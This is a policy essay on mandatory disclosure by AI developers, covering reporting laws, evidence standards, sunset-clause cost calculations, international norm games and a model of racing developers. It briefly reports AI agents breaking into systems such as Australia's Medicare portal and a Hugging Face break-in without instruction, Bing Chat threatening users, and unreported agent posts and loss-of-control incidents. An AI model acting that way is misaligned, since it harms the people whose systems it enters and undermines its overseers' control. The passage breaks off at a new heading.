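*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) compares 18 disclosure policies to find out why some work better than others. In its account, readers must want the information, get it when they are making a decision, understand it and have a real alternative. Their choices must then change in a way the company notices, and the company must respond by reducing the harm, not just by making its figures look better. Disclosure works best when it becomes part of the routine decisions of both readers and companies.

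A good report on safeguards can have little effect if any step between its publication and a change in the developer's conduct fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of business customers read the report, half of them understand it well enough to compare developers, and a fifth of those can easily switch. Only 3% will change supplier (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2), and the developer may never learn why.

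Disclosure is less likely to change conduct in cases of misuse, because the victims usually aren't the customers. Someone deceived by a fake persona on a dating app can't avoid the harm by choosing a developer with better account monitoring, the way a diner can avoid a restaurant with a bad grade. Like people living near a factory, victims of misuse depend on regulators, investors, journalists or courts to act for them. Disclosures about misuse should therefore be written mainly for those readers.

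Allison-Hope and Wallace reach a compatible conclusion from their work on sustainability reporting. They want AI companies to publish reports on a regular schedule, for a known reader. The reports should include everything material, meaning anything that could reasonably be expected to influence that reader's decisions if it were omitted or misstated. They should also be comparable between companies and use the same methods and categories every year.

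To compare two developers' safeguards, a regulator would need results based on the same types of attack, the same number of attempts and the same definition of success. But Anthropic and OpenAI currently test different things, and Anthropic changed the unit in its child-safety figures from one half-year to the next. A company may have good reason to change a definition, but it should then publish figures under both the old and new definitions for at least one period.

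Making reports comparable creates a risk, because once every developer reports its block rate on the same test, each has a reason to train for that test. An outside evaluator could reduce this risk by keeping the definitions fixed and writing new attacks each time. A report can also be punctual and comparable but still wrong. Fung and colleagues emphasize enforcement and penalties for poor reporting, which Allison-Hope and Wallace discuss much less.

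### What nobody has shown about AI developers

No study has yet shown that system cards, threat reports, referral figures or incident reports reduce misuse or lead developers to build better safeguards. There are only suggestive cases. OpenAI tightened its referral rules after the Canadian government questioned it, and promised a framework for reporting misalignment after outsiders discovered its agents' posts on a wiki. In both cases the company changed its stated policy under pressure, but nobody has measured whether fewer people were harmed. Transparency scores measure what companies publish, so they can't be used to tell whether disclosure has these effects.

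The method that Romanosky and colleagues used will be hard to apply to AI developers. They could compare dozens of states whose laws took effect on different dates, but a handful of large developers sell much the same models everywhere. A developer that improves its monitoring to satisfy New York will probably improve it in Texas too, which leaves researchers without an unaffected group for comparison.

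A small experiment could get around this. An outside evaluator would test many developers' safeguards every few months, using the same newly written attacks, and send each company its results in private. It would then publish the failure rates, but not the attack methods, for a randomly chosen half of the less dangerous weaknesses. If developers fixed the published weaknesses faster than the unpublished ones, that would be the first good evidence that publicity itself changes their conduct.

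## Accountability now or later

No one has yet shown that disclosure makes AI developers behave better, so governments have to decide whether to require it before they know how well it works. The EU and three American states have passed incident-reporting laws, but Congress has not.

People who want governments to act now mostly make four arguments: rules are easier to shape before an industry's practices are set, lost records can't be recovered, some harms are permanent, and AI improves faster than legislatures pass laws.

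### Before habits harden

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can still control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. He warned that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

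The argument for early disclosure rules is based on the assumptions that developers' practices are becoming established, that changing them will be harder later, and that legislators already know enough to ask for something useful. The first assumption seems right, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each sort misuse into their own categories and have presumably built software and trained staff around them. A common format would be fairly easy to introduce while only a handful of companies publish threat reports.

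Whether legislators know enough is less clear, but they need to know less to require a report than to set a limit. A regulator can ask how many accounts a developer banned for surveillance without knowing how much harm the surveillance did. The regulator would need a decent estimate of that harm to block a model's release on the same grounds.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can correct quickly and cheaply, keep several options open, and keep looking for mistakes. This advice is more cautious than "regulate early". Collingridge called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost". Genus and Stirling complain that many scholars cite the dilemma without engaging much with this advice. The advice applies to laws as well as technologies, since a legislature can be wrong about a reporting rule.

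Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but not hopeless. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that governments often caught up. For example, they started cleaning up cars only after letting millions of dirty ones onto the road. They could catch up because regulators understood how the pollution did harm, and because the environment could withstand it long enough for them to act.

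Parson puts AI among the technologies that are harder to control because they are so loosely defined that their risks depend heavily on how people use them. Early controls on these technologies can restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. Parson still thinks governments may have to act under uncertainty, provided they can tighten or loosen the controls as they learn. That seems right, and it means that how easily a rule can be changed matters nearly as much as when it is introduced.

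### Lost records and permanent harm

A regulator who asks in 2030 how people misused AI in 2026 will have to rely on whatever records still exist. The argument for requiring records now depends on the assumptions that someone will need them, that companies won't reliably keep them voluntarily, and that nobody will be able to reconstruct them later.

Some evidence supports each of these assumptions. For example, METR couldn't test the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI had deactivated it. Incidents can also surface late. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* lists two from May and June 2026 that came to light only after the Hugging Face case.

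Companies also have a reason not to write down dangers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help the other side in court. A company that follows such advice will have fewer records to disclose, even if it is honest when a regulator asks.

Casper and colleagues also discuss Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that Microsoft launched in February 2023 and that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind them. Nobody was hurt, but an explanation could have helped other developers.

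Logs of conversations are private, and a large store of them is attractive to thieves and to some governments. A duty to keep records should therefore cover test results, changes to safeguards, internal decisions and the evidence from cases a developer has already investigated, but not every conversation. Legislators could require developers to keep these records for five years and decide later who may read them.

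The argument from permanent harm holds only if such harm is possible, could happen before the evidence is conclusive, and would be less likely if we acted now. The first condition is hard to deny after Tumbler Ridge, and no developer can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

A good record so far is also weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. If each launch had a 10% chance of disaster, nine in a row would still succeed about 39% of the time (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). Engineers who relied on the record alone could easily have missed a serious danger.

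Showing that a particular early measure would help is much harder. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, accepts that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable for severe harms. But it warns that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, and it puts off addressing some risks until more is known about the capabilities behind them. Permanent harm is therefore a good reason for precautions that are easy to adopt, such as record-keeping, and a weaker reason for burdensome ones that may not work.

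### Whether AI outruns legislation

The writer Larry Downes argued in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. According to Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), Downes mostly welcomed this gap, but most scholars of technology policy treat it as a problem. Anyone who cites the gap to argue for early rules is assuming that AI advances faster than legislators expect, that laws take a long time to pass, and that harm soon follows a new capability.

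In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
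| Score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
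| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Not by now (most forecasters) | None so far |

Todd's forecasts were higher than most but still too low on both tests. A plausible explanation is that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so many forecasters, including Todd, guessed something between the old trend and the new one.

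Todd chose which forecasts to score, and several were Todd's own. AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a different impression. Of the five prominent predictions it had settled by August 2026, four had failed because they overestimated how quickly AI would advance, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But five is a tiny sample, and the site deliberately tracks the "loudest" predictions. The two results are compatible, since Todd also found that company leaders were a little too optimistic, with their six-month predictions tending to come true in six to 18 months.

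There is good evidence that AI has moved faster than most people expected, but the evidence that laws are always slow is more mixed. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the reporting duty until August 2026, 29 months later. By contrast, California's SB 53 took effect about three months after it became law. A legislature can act quickly if the duty is simple, but it will still struggle to predict which capabilities the law will have to deal with.

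Todd's scoring doesn't show how soon harm follows a new capability. The weak effects on GDP and jobs fit what the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect, which is that AI will change the economy slowly because organizations take years to adopt it. But in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Misuse can therefore occur well before the economic benefits.

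Legislators who accept this argument should tie duties to what a model can do, not to a predicted date. The duties would then apply sooner if progress is faster than expected and never apply if it stalls.

### The case for waiting

Opponents of early rules argue that such rules tend to target the wrong risks, burden small developers, favour established companies and outlive their usefulness. Some also fear that domestic rules would help foreign rivals, though whether they would depends on what other countries do.

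In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor develop the argument about wrong risks by objecting to policies that rest on estimated probabilities of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident because there have been many similar accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor an accurate model, so their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

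Their 2026 essay gives two historical examples. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a US senator introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping, so strict and lasting controls could have done a lot of damage.

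Recent incident-reporting laws are also poorly targeted, since the American states' definitions probably miss most of the known break-ins by AI agents. This supports the claim that early drafters guess badly. But because the definitions were too narrow, the mistake left the public uninformed and placed very little burden on developers, and waiting to legislate would not have produced more reports.

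Compliance can burden small developers more than large ones. If it costs $1 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company with $10 million in sales and 0.002% for one with $50 billion. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already committed to some of the most demanding practices they propose. That answers the concern for those three companies, but not for one with 20 employees. Exempting small developers would be a better answer. SB 53 does this indirectly by covering only models trained with a huge amount of computing power. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a company wrongly covered by a reporting rule would just have some unnecessary paperwork.

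Established companies can also gain from rules that keep competitors out. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about licences for powerful models and bans on open weights, which would leave fewer organizations in control of AI and make a failure at any of them more dangerous. They prefer to build resilience, society's capacity to limit and recover from harm, for example by securing hospitals' computers and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Reporting requirements have much less effect on who can build a model, although complicated requirements would still favour companies with large legal departments.

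The best argument for waiting is that rules are hard to repeal. Once a rule exists, officials administer it, consultants sell help with it, and companies that have already paid to comply may want new competitors to pay too. The United States eventually lifted its encryption controls, but that took both court rulings and action by the executive branch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

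These arguments are strongest against limits on what developers may build or release. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call transparency "unconditionally helpful" for reducing risk. They include transparency requirements, duties to report adverse events, and whistleblower protection among policies that would help however AI develops. They also point to a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how people actually misuse AI, which developers' reports could help remedy. A reviewer for the legal site Jotwell notes that their case against acting on speculative risks doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

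### How much evidence should come first

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, and argued that policy must rest on empirical evidence. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published a few months later, called the difficulty with this an "evidence dilemma". If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities could leave society unprepared or make the risk impossible to reduce. The report suggested that governments may ease the dilemma with measures that take effect when new evidence of a risk appears, and by requiring developers to provide evidence of safety before release.

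Researchers disagree about which side of the dilemma is worse. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in a 2024 article that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments make heavy policy commitments. They wanted researchers to classify the risks and study the marginal risk of each, meaning the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with existing technology. In 2025 Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including Narayanan, published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in *Science*.

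In a reply to the 2024 article, Casper and colleagues argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to get. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing a ban, but they consider it a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce information.

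The point is particularly strong for misuse. To estimate the marginal risk of AI-assisted surveillance, for example, a researcher needs to know what people asked a model to do and how much it helped, and developers hold most of that information. If a government requires reports only after outside researchers have measured marginal risk, it may wait a very long time.

Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules, such as duties to report incidents, monitor models after release and assess risks. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, while the United States had adopted one, a government institute for AI safety. SB 53 and the other state laws have since added some of the rules the United States lacked.

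Their comparison with the tobacco industry is less convincing. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies did demand more research to delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues show that some recent arguments about AI sound similar. They also found that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company ties that it did not disclose. Readers should have been told about those ties. But scientists had strong evidence by the mid-1960s that smoking caused cancer, whereas the evidence on many AI risks really was thin in 2024, so a demand for more of it could be sincere even if it also suited the industry.

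The two groups' practical proposals differ less than their rhetoric. Bommasani and colleagues also called for incident reporting and monitoring in 2024, though according to Casper and colleagues they gave regulators no particular role in it. The main remaining question is whether reporting should be compulsory. Casper and colleagues have the better case, because a company that reports voluntarily can leave out whatever embarrasses it.

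*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) also started from the evidence dilemma and took experts' disagreement as a sign of fundamental uncertainty about AI's future. Three months later, California adopted SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure and doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model. That was a sensible choice given what legislators knew. Many researchers want something similar elsewhere. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asked policymakers to set up reporting systems for leading developers that would generate evidence for research.

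### What a rule costs if nobody can repeal it

A calculation with invented numbers shows why repeal matters so much. Suppose a reporting rule costs 2 units a year. If misuse proves severe, data from the first year will help people avert 50 units of harm. If misuse proves mild, the data will avert nothing. Legislators can repeal the rule after a year, so it pays if:

chance of severe misuse × 50 > 2

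The rule is therefore worthwhile if the chance is above 4%. Now suppose nobody can repeal the rule for ten years. It costs 20 in total and its data still avert 50, so the threshold rises to 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. Legislators would then need to be ten times as sure of the same danger to justify the rule.

| Terms of the rule | Expected cost | Chance of severe misuse needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ends after one year | 2 | 4% |
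| Ends after three years | 6 | 12% |
| Even chance of ending after one year or lasting ten | 11 | 22% |
| Lasts ten years | 20 | 40% |

Someone who puts the chance of severe misuse at 15% should support the three-year rule and oppose the ten-year one. Many disputes about whether to act now may really be about whether legislators will correct a mistake later.

An expiry date, often called a sunset clause, makes a useless rule easier to remove, because its supporters have to win a vote to keep it rather than its opponents having to win one to repeal it. Three years seems more reasonable than one, which is probably too short for developers to set up their systems and for regulators to compare the reports.

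Expiry dates also have a drawback, which is that a useful rule may lapse because the legislature is busy or companies lobby against renewal. Legislators can reduce this risk by scheduling an independent review about a year before the rule expires. The duty to preserve existing records should also last longer than the duty to file new reports, or companies could delete the evidence as soon as the rule ended.

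The calculation assumes that someone acts on the data, which favors reporting. If the chance of that is only one in four, the expected benefit in the severe case falls from 50 to 12.5. The threshold for the one-year rule then rises to 16%, and the ten-year rule is never worth adopting, even if severe misuse is certain. This is a serious objection, so a legislature that requires reports should also pay for people to read them and follow up.

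### Why reporting should not depend on limits

Bills often combine reporting duties with limits on development. Suppose the chance of severe misuse is 20%, and a limit reduces benefits by 30 units through delay but prevents another 50 units of harm if misuse is severe.

| Policy | Expected cost | Expected harm averted | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting only | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Limit only | 30 | 10 | −20 |
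| Both at once | 32 | 20 | −12 |
| Reporting first, then the limit if misuse proves severe | 8 | 20 | 12 |

A legislator who can only vote on the reporting rule and the limit together should vote no, and the worthwhile reporting rule then fails along with the limit. Passing the reporting rule first gives the best result, because the government imposes the limit only in the 20% of cases where it turns out to be needed. The difference between 8 and 12 is the value of using early information to decide about the limit.

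This order works badly if the worst harm could happen while the government is still collecting data. For such cases, a legislature can define in advance what evidence would trigger a limit, so it doesn't have to start a new bill in an emergency. *Radical Optionality*, from the Institute for Law & AI, argues more broadly for building governments' capacity now to respond to many possible futures. It assumes a real possibility that within ten years AI will transform society as much as farming or industry did. Misuse is already happening, so the case for reporting it doesn't depend on that assumption.

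Critics worry that reporting leads to limits anyway, because every report gives regulators a reason to ask for more power. Casper and colleagues accept that this happens, but answer that policymakers would adopt any new limits because the information had persuaded them. That answer is mostly good, but it is less reassuring when the information is partial and alarming, as it was during the week of confused warnings about cryptography in December 2026. Separate votes on reporting and limits would at least give legislators time to check what the reports mean.

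### Microsoft asks for rules

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) argues for acting now. It calls for governments to test the most advanced models before release, and for the law to require this testing. It also proposes limits on autonomous AI research that grow stricter as the risk increases, and identity checks on customers who buy very large amounts of computing power or get access to high-risk capabilities. Microsoft cites the loss-of-control incidents of the previous six months and treats uncertainty as a reason to build adaptable rules before a crisis.

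Microsoft separates three activities that existing laws tend to combine. Companies would have to report defined critical incidents, would work with governments to contain them, and could share near misses and warning signs under legal protection. This division is useful because companies might hide near misses for fear of lawsuits if they had no legal protection, but they should still have to report events that the public has a right to know about.

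Microsoft has a lot to gain from how the requirements are written. It sells AI services and computing power, and it can afford tests that would strain a smaller rival's budget. It also wants governments to build on emerging industry standards and practices and to involve industry experts from the start. Regulators need that expertise, but companies that help write a test may write one they already pass. Microsoft says governments should keep authority over the requirements, but they will have little real authority unless they have enough technical staff to challenge the industry's experts.

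Some of the proposals would also be costly for Microsoft. It would have to check the identities of its cloud customers, and a government could restrict access to the computing power Microsoft sells. A company's support for rules is more credible when the rules would bind its own business.

Microsoft wants legislation to authorize a series of measures in advance, starting with more information and testing and ending, if necessary, with restrictions on computing power. The order is sensible, but legislators should vote on the reporting duties separately so that a dispute about computing power doesn't delay them. Microsoft can disclose more without waiting for a law, and could start with a full account of what went wrong with Bing Chat.

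## The case for international norms

National disclosure laws mostly bind developers that do business in the country that passed them. In much of the misuse described so far, the developer, the user and the victims were in different countries. For example, a consultant in Mali used an American company's model to build a surveillance system for the Malian state.

The argument for international norms has four steps:

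1. Misuse crosses borders, so people in one country suffer when a safeguard fails in another.
2. A user banned by one developer can move to a model from another country.
3. A developer pays the full cost of its safeguards, while everyone shares the benefit.
4. National rules therefore leave gaps, which shared norms could fill.

### Testing the four steps

The evidence that AI harms cross borders is very strong. Even the Tumbler Ridge case involved a Canadian user and a Californian company. Models also act across borders without instruction, as OpenAI's agent did when it breached Australia's Medicare portal. American hacking law offers little help in such a case. Fischer and Presta point out that it requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, and it is unclear who that would be when an agent acts by itself.

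There is less evidence for the second step. The campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. But nobody has measured how many banned users move to another model, or how much they lose by moving. A banned user who has to settle for a weaker model may do less damage, so a ban can still be useful.

Suppose, for illustration, that account monitoring costs a developer $10 million a year and prevents $50 million of harm worldwide. Of that harm, $15 million would have fallen on the developer's home country, including $2 million on the developer itself through lawsuits and lost customers. A developer that considered only its own finances wouldn't pay for the monitoring, but its government would have good reason to require it.

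Now suppose half of the banned users switch to foreign models and do just as much harm with them. The monitoring then prevents only $25 million of harm, including $7.5 million at home. The home country loses by requiring monitoring, although the world as a whole still gains. If other countries required similar monitoring, fewer banned users could continue doing harm by switching models, and the benefit at home would rise back towards $15 million.

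Developers spend some money on safeguards even without an international rule, partly because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity. The third step therefore shows only that they will probably spend too little.

The fourth step is easy to overstate, because the EU's rules cover foreign companies that sell there, and a developer with one product for the whole world may follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere. But a developer that doesn't need the European market can ignore European law, and a small country has little leverage over a company in San Francisco. Even though Australia is a fairly large market, OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government about the breach.

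### Whether open-weight models defeat the argument

One objection to norms for hosted models is that they just push abusers towards models they can download and run themselves. This is a good objection for misuse that doesn't need the best model. A scammer who wants flattering messages can probably get them from an older open-weight model, so better account monitoring may do little to stop such scams in the long run. The objection is weaker for misuse that requires the most capable models or a lot of computing power.

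A norm that relies only on monitoring accounts does not work for open-weight models. A norm can also apply to the decision to release the weights, for example by calling for a staged release and tests with the safeguards removed. Open-weight models make a norm about pre-release checks more important, but also harder to maintain, because one developer that ignores it can undo much of the others' work.

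China and the United States, the two leading AI countries, have strategic reasons to release more model weights. China wants other countries to adopt its cheaper open models, and American companies already use some of them, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America needs more open models of its own to compete. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists open-source models among the issues the two governments need to address in their talks.

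### Two countries and two different games

Whether a norm can hold without enforcement depends on what each country gains by breaking it. Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to require strong safeguards. A country that requires them loses 4 units, because its developers release models later and block some legitimate work. Each country's safeguards prevent 3 units of harm at home and 3 in the other country. If both countries require safeguards, each gets 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. If only A does, A gets 3 − 4 = −1, while B gets 3 and loses nothing.

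| Prisoner's dilemma | B keeps safeguards | B cuts them |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safeguards** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| **A cuts them** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A is 1 unit better off if it cuts its safeguards, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both cut them and get nothing, although each would get 2 units if both kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

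Now suppose that most banned users can switch to the other country's models. If only one country has safeguards, they prevent just 1 unit of harm in each country, because most abusers switch. If both countries have them, abusers gain nothing by switching, and each country avoids 6 units of harm, while safeguards still cost 4.

| Assurance game | B keeps safeguards | B cuts them |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safeguards** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −3, B gets 1 |
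| **A cuts them** | A gets 1, B gets −3 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Country A now prefers to keep its safeguards if country B keeps them, and to cut them if B cuts them, which makes this an assurance game. In this game, the ease with which users can switch models gives each country a reason to match the other's safeguards.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a norm without consequences achieves nothing. Even if A is certain B will keep its safeguards, A gains by cutting its own. The countries need a penalty of more than 1 unit, such as lost access to a market. If they expect to deal with each other for years, B can also threaten to cut its safeguards in return. A would then gain 1 unit once and lose 2 every year afterwards. That threat works only if B can find out that A has cheated.

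In the assurance game, A only needs enough confidence in B. If A believes that B will keep its safeguards with probability *p*, then A should keep its own if:

2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > *p*, which means *p* > 75%

Two countries that both prefer caution will both cut their safeguards if each is only 70% confident that the other will keep its own. At 80%, they can both keep them without fines or inspectors with special powers. Published test results, outside evaluations and prompt incident reports can all raise this confidence if they are believable.

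Some people at the leading companies talk as if they were in an assurance game. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees had signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he hoped for "voluntary slowdowns" until shared safety standards exist, and that governments should make international coordination a top priority (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). But signing a statement is easy, and these people don't decide for their governments. President Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads on AI "wins", which suggests he sees a contest with only one winner.

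Different kinds of misuse probably fit different games. No government gains much when romance scammers or amateur weapon makers use its country's models, so an assurance game describes those cases reasonably well. Surveillance and covert propaganda are different because governments are often the customers. An intelligence service that wants to profile dissidents benefits from weak safeguards even if it is sure that every other country has strong ones.

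### Why knowing a rival's strength can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

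A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters in the race compared with skimping on safety. When µ is small, a team can get far ahead by skimping.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium for three states of knowledge. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the table, *n* is the number of teams, *x* is the winner's capability, Δ is its lead over the second-best team, and *k* is *en* − *e* + 1.

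| What each team knows | Winner's level of safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | µ/(*en*), or 1 if µ ≥ *en* | 1 − µ/(*en*), or 0 if µ ≥ *en* |
| Only its own capability | *x*/*k*, or 1 if *x* ≥ *k* | 1 − *n*µ/((*n*+1)*k*) if µ < *k*; *k*ⁿ/((*n*+1)µⁿ) if µ ≥ *k* |
| Every team's capability | Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ ≥ *e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n*+1)) if µ < *e*; add (µ−*e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n*+1)µⁿ) if µ ≥ *e* |

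If two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2 know nothing about capabilities, each chooses complete safety. A team that reduced its safety by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point, but it would also add a 1% risk of disaster to the half of races it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain.

If each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is one in three, because teams that know they are weak take risks to compensate. If teams also know each other's capabilities, the chance rises to five in twelve, or about 42%. A leader that knows its rival is only 0.3 behind sets its safety at 0.3, because the rival then couldn't overtake it even by dropping every precaution. The leader thereby accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

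The formulas give these results for other cases:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | µ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and in these cases more teams make it more dangerous. The last row is an exception to the general pattern because, when enmity is low and skimping on safety helps a lot, the race is safer if teams know about each other than if each knows only about itself. In every row, the race is still safest when teams know about neither themselves nor each other.

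In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could reasonably argue that teams hardly knew their own capability, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build powerful AI. Nobody can return to that ignorance now that companies sell their AI models and anyone can test them. Their model of AI development also assumes a single race with one winner and treats disasters as accidents, so it applies to misuse only by analogy.

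The model still gives a good reason to treat disclosures about capabilities differently from disclosures about safeguards. In the model, the danger comes from developers learning how close a rival is. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its AI systems could create this danger, even with the technical details redacted. Information about safeguards can reduce it, because in an assurance game, developers have more reason to keep their safeguards when they know that others are keeping theirs.

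Developers should therefore publish a lot about how well their safeguards work, what misuse they have found and which incidents have occurred. They should tell regulators and outside evaluators, in confidence, precisely what their unreleased models can do. The public still needs a rough idea of capabilities to judge whether the safeguards are strong enough. Broad tiers like OpenAI's can provide this without revealing exactly how far ahead a company is. Secrecy can also make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge.

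### How norms spread without enforcement

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe how a norm can spread between countries with no world government to enforce it. They suggest looking for evidence of a norm in the excuses people make. For example, the United States kept explaining why it needed land mines in South Korea, which would have been unnecessary if nobody had objected to them. By that test, OpenAI's apology to Australia is early evidence of a norm of prompt notification.

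In their account, a norm begins with people who campaign for it. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker deeply affected by the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the Red Cross. It had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. If campaigners win over enough governments, the norm reaches a tipping point and others quickly follow. Governments that join late often face little pressure at home, but they want to look legitimate, fit in with their peers and be well thought of. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

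Women's suffrage is an example of a norm that lasted. It took from 1848 to 1930 for 20 countries to adopt it, and about 48 more did so in the next 20 years. Before 1930, no country adopted it without strong pressure from its own suffrage organizations, but some later adopters faced no such pressure.

The international campaign against alcohol failed, even though many of the same people organized it. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms spread best between cultures if they promote legal equality or protect vulnerable people from bodily harm. Norms against drinking and smoking grew stronger later, as more people learned about fetal alcohol syndrome and second-hand smoke. This explanation is plausible, but such explanations are easy to find after the fact. Finnemore and Sikkink cite a scholar who objects that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons, yet only they were banned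 in this way.

If the explanation is right, a general norm of transparency will spread slowly, because breaking it has no obvious victim. A more specific norm has a better chance, such as requiring a developer to tell people within 72 hours if its model has broken into their computers. That would protect identifiable people, and it resembles what software companies already do when they find a flaw.

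Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively estimate that norms rarely reach a tipping point before a third of all countries have adopted them, which would be about 64 of the United Nations' 193 members. In September 2026, 20 countries, including Germany and Canada but not the United States, called for a global body to oversee AI (Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). Supporting an oversight body is a bigger commitment than supporting disclosure, so that number doesn't directly measure support for a reporting norm.

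It also matters which countries join. About 60 governments supported a ban on land mines by May 1997. Britain and France, which both produced mines, began supporting it that year, and by December 124 governments did. The norm spread even though the United States stayed out, but Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left the treaty because they fear Russia, which never joined. An AI norm would be much harder to establish without the United States or China, because their companies make the most capable models.

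Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, which helps because campaigners can put pressure on them directly, as environmentalists did with McDonald's over its sandwich packaging. If six leading developers adopted a three-day deadline for notifying victims of break-ins, this would probably do more good than an agreement signed by 50 governments with no AI industry.

### Sovereignty and rivals who cheat

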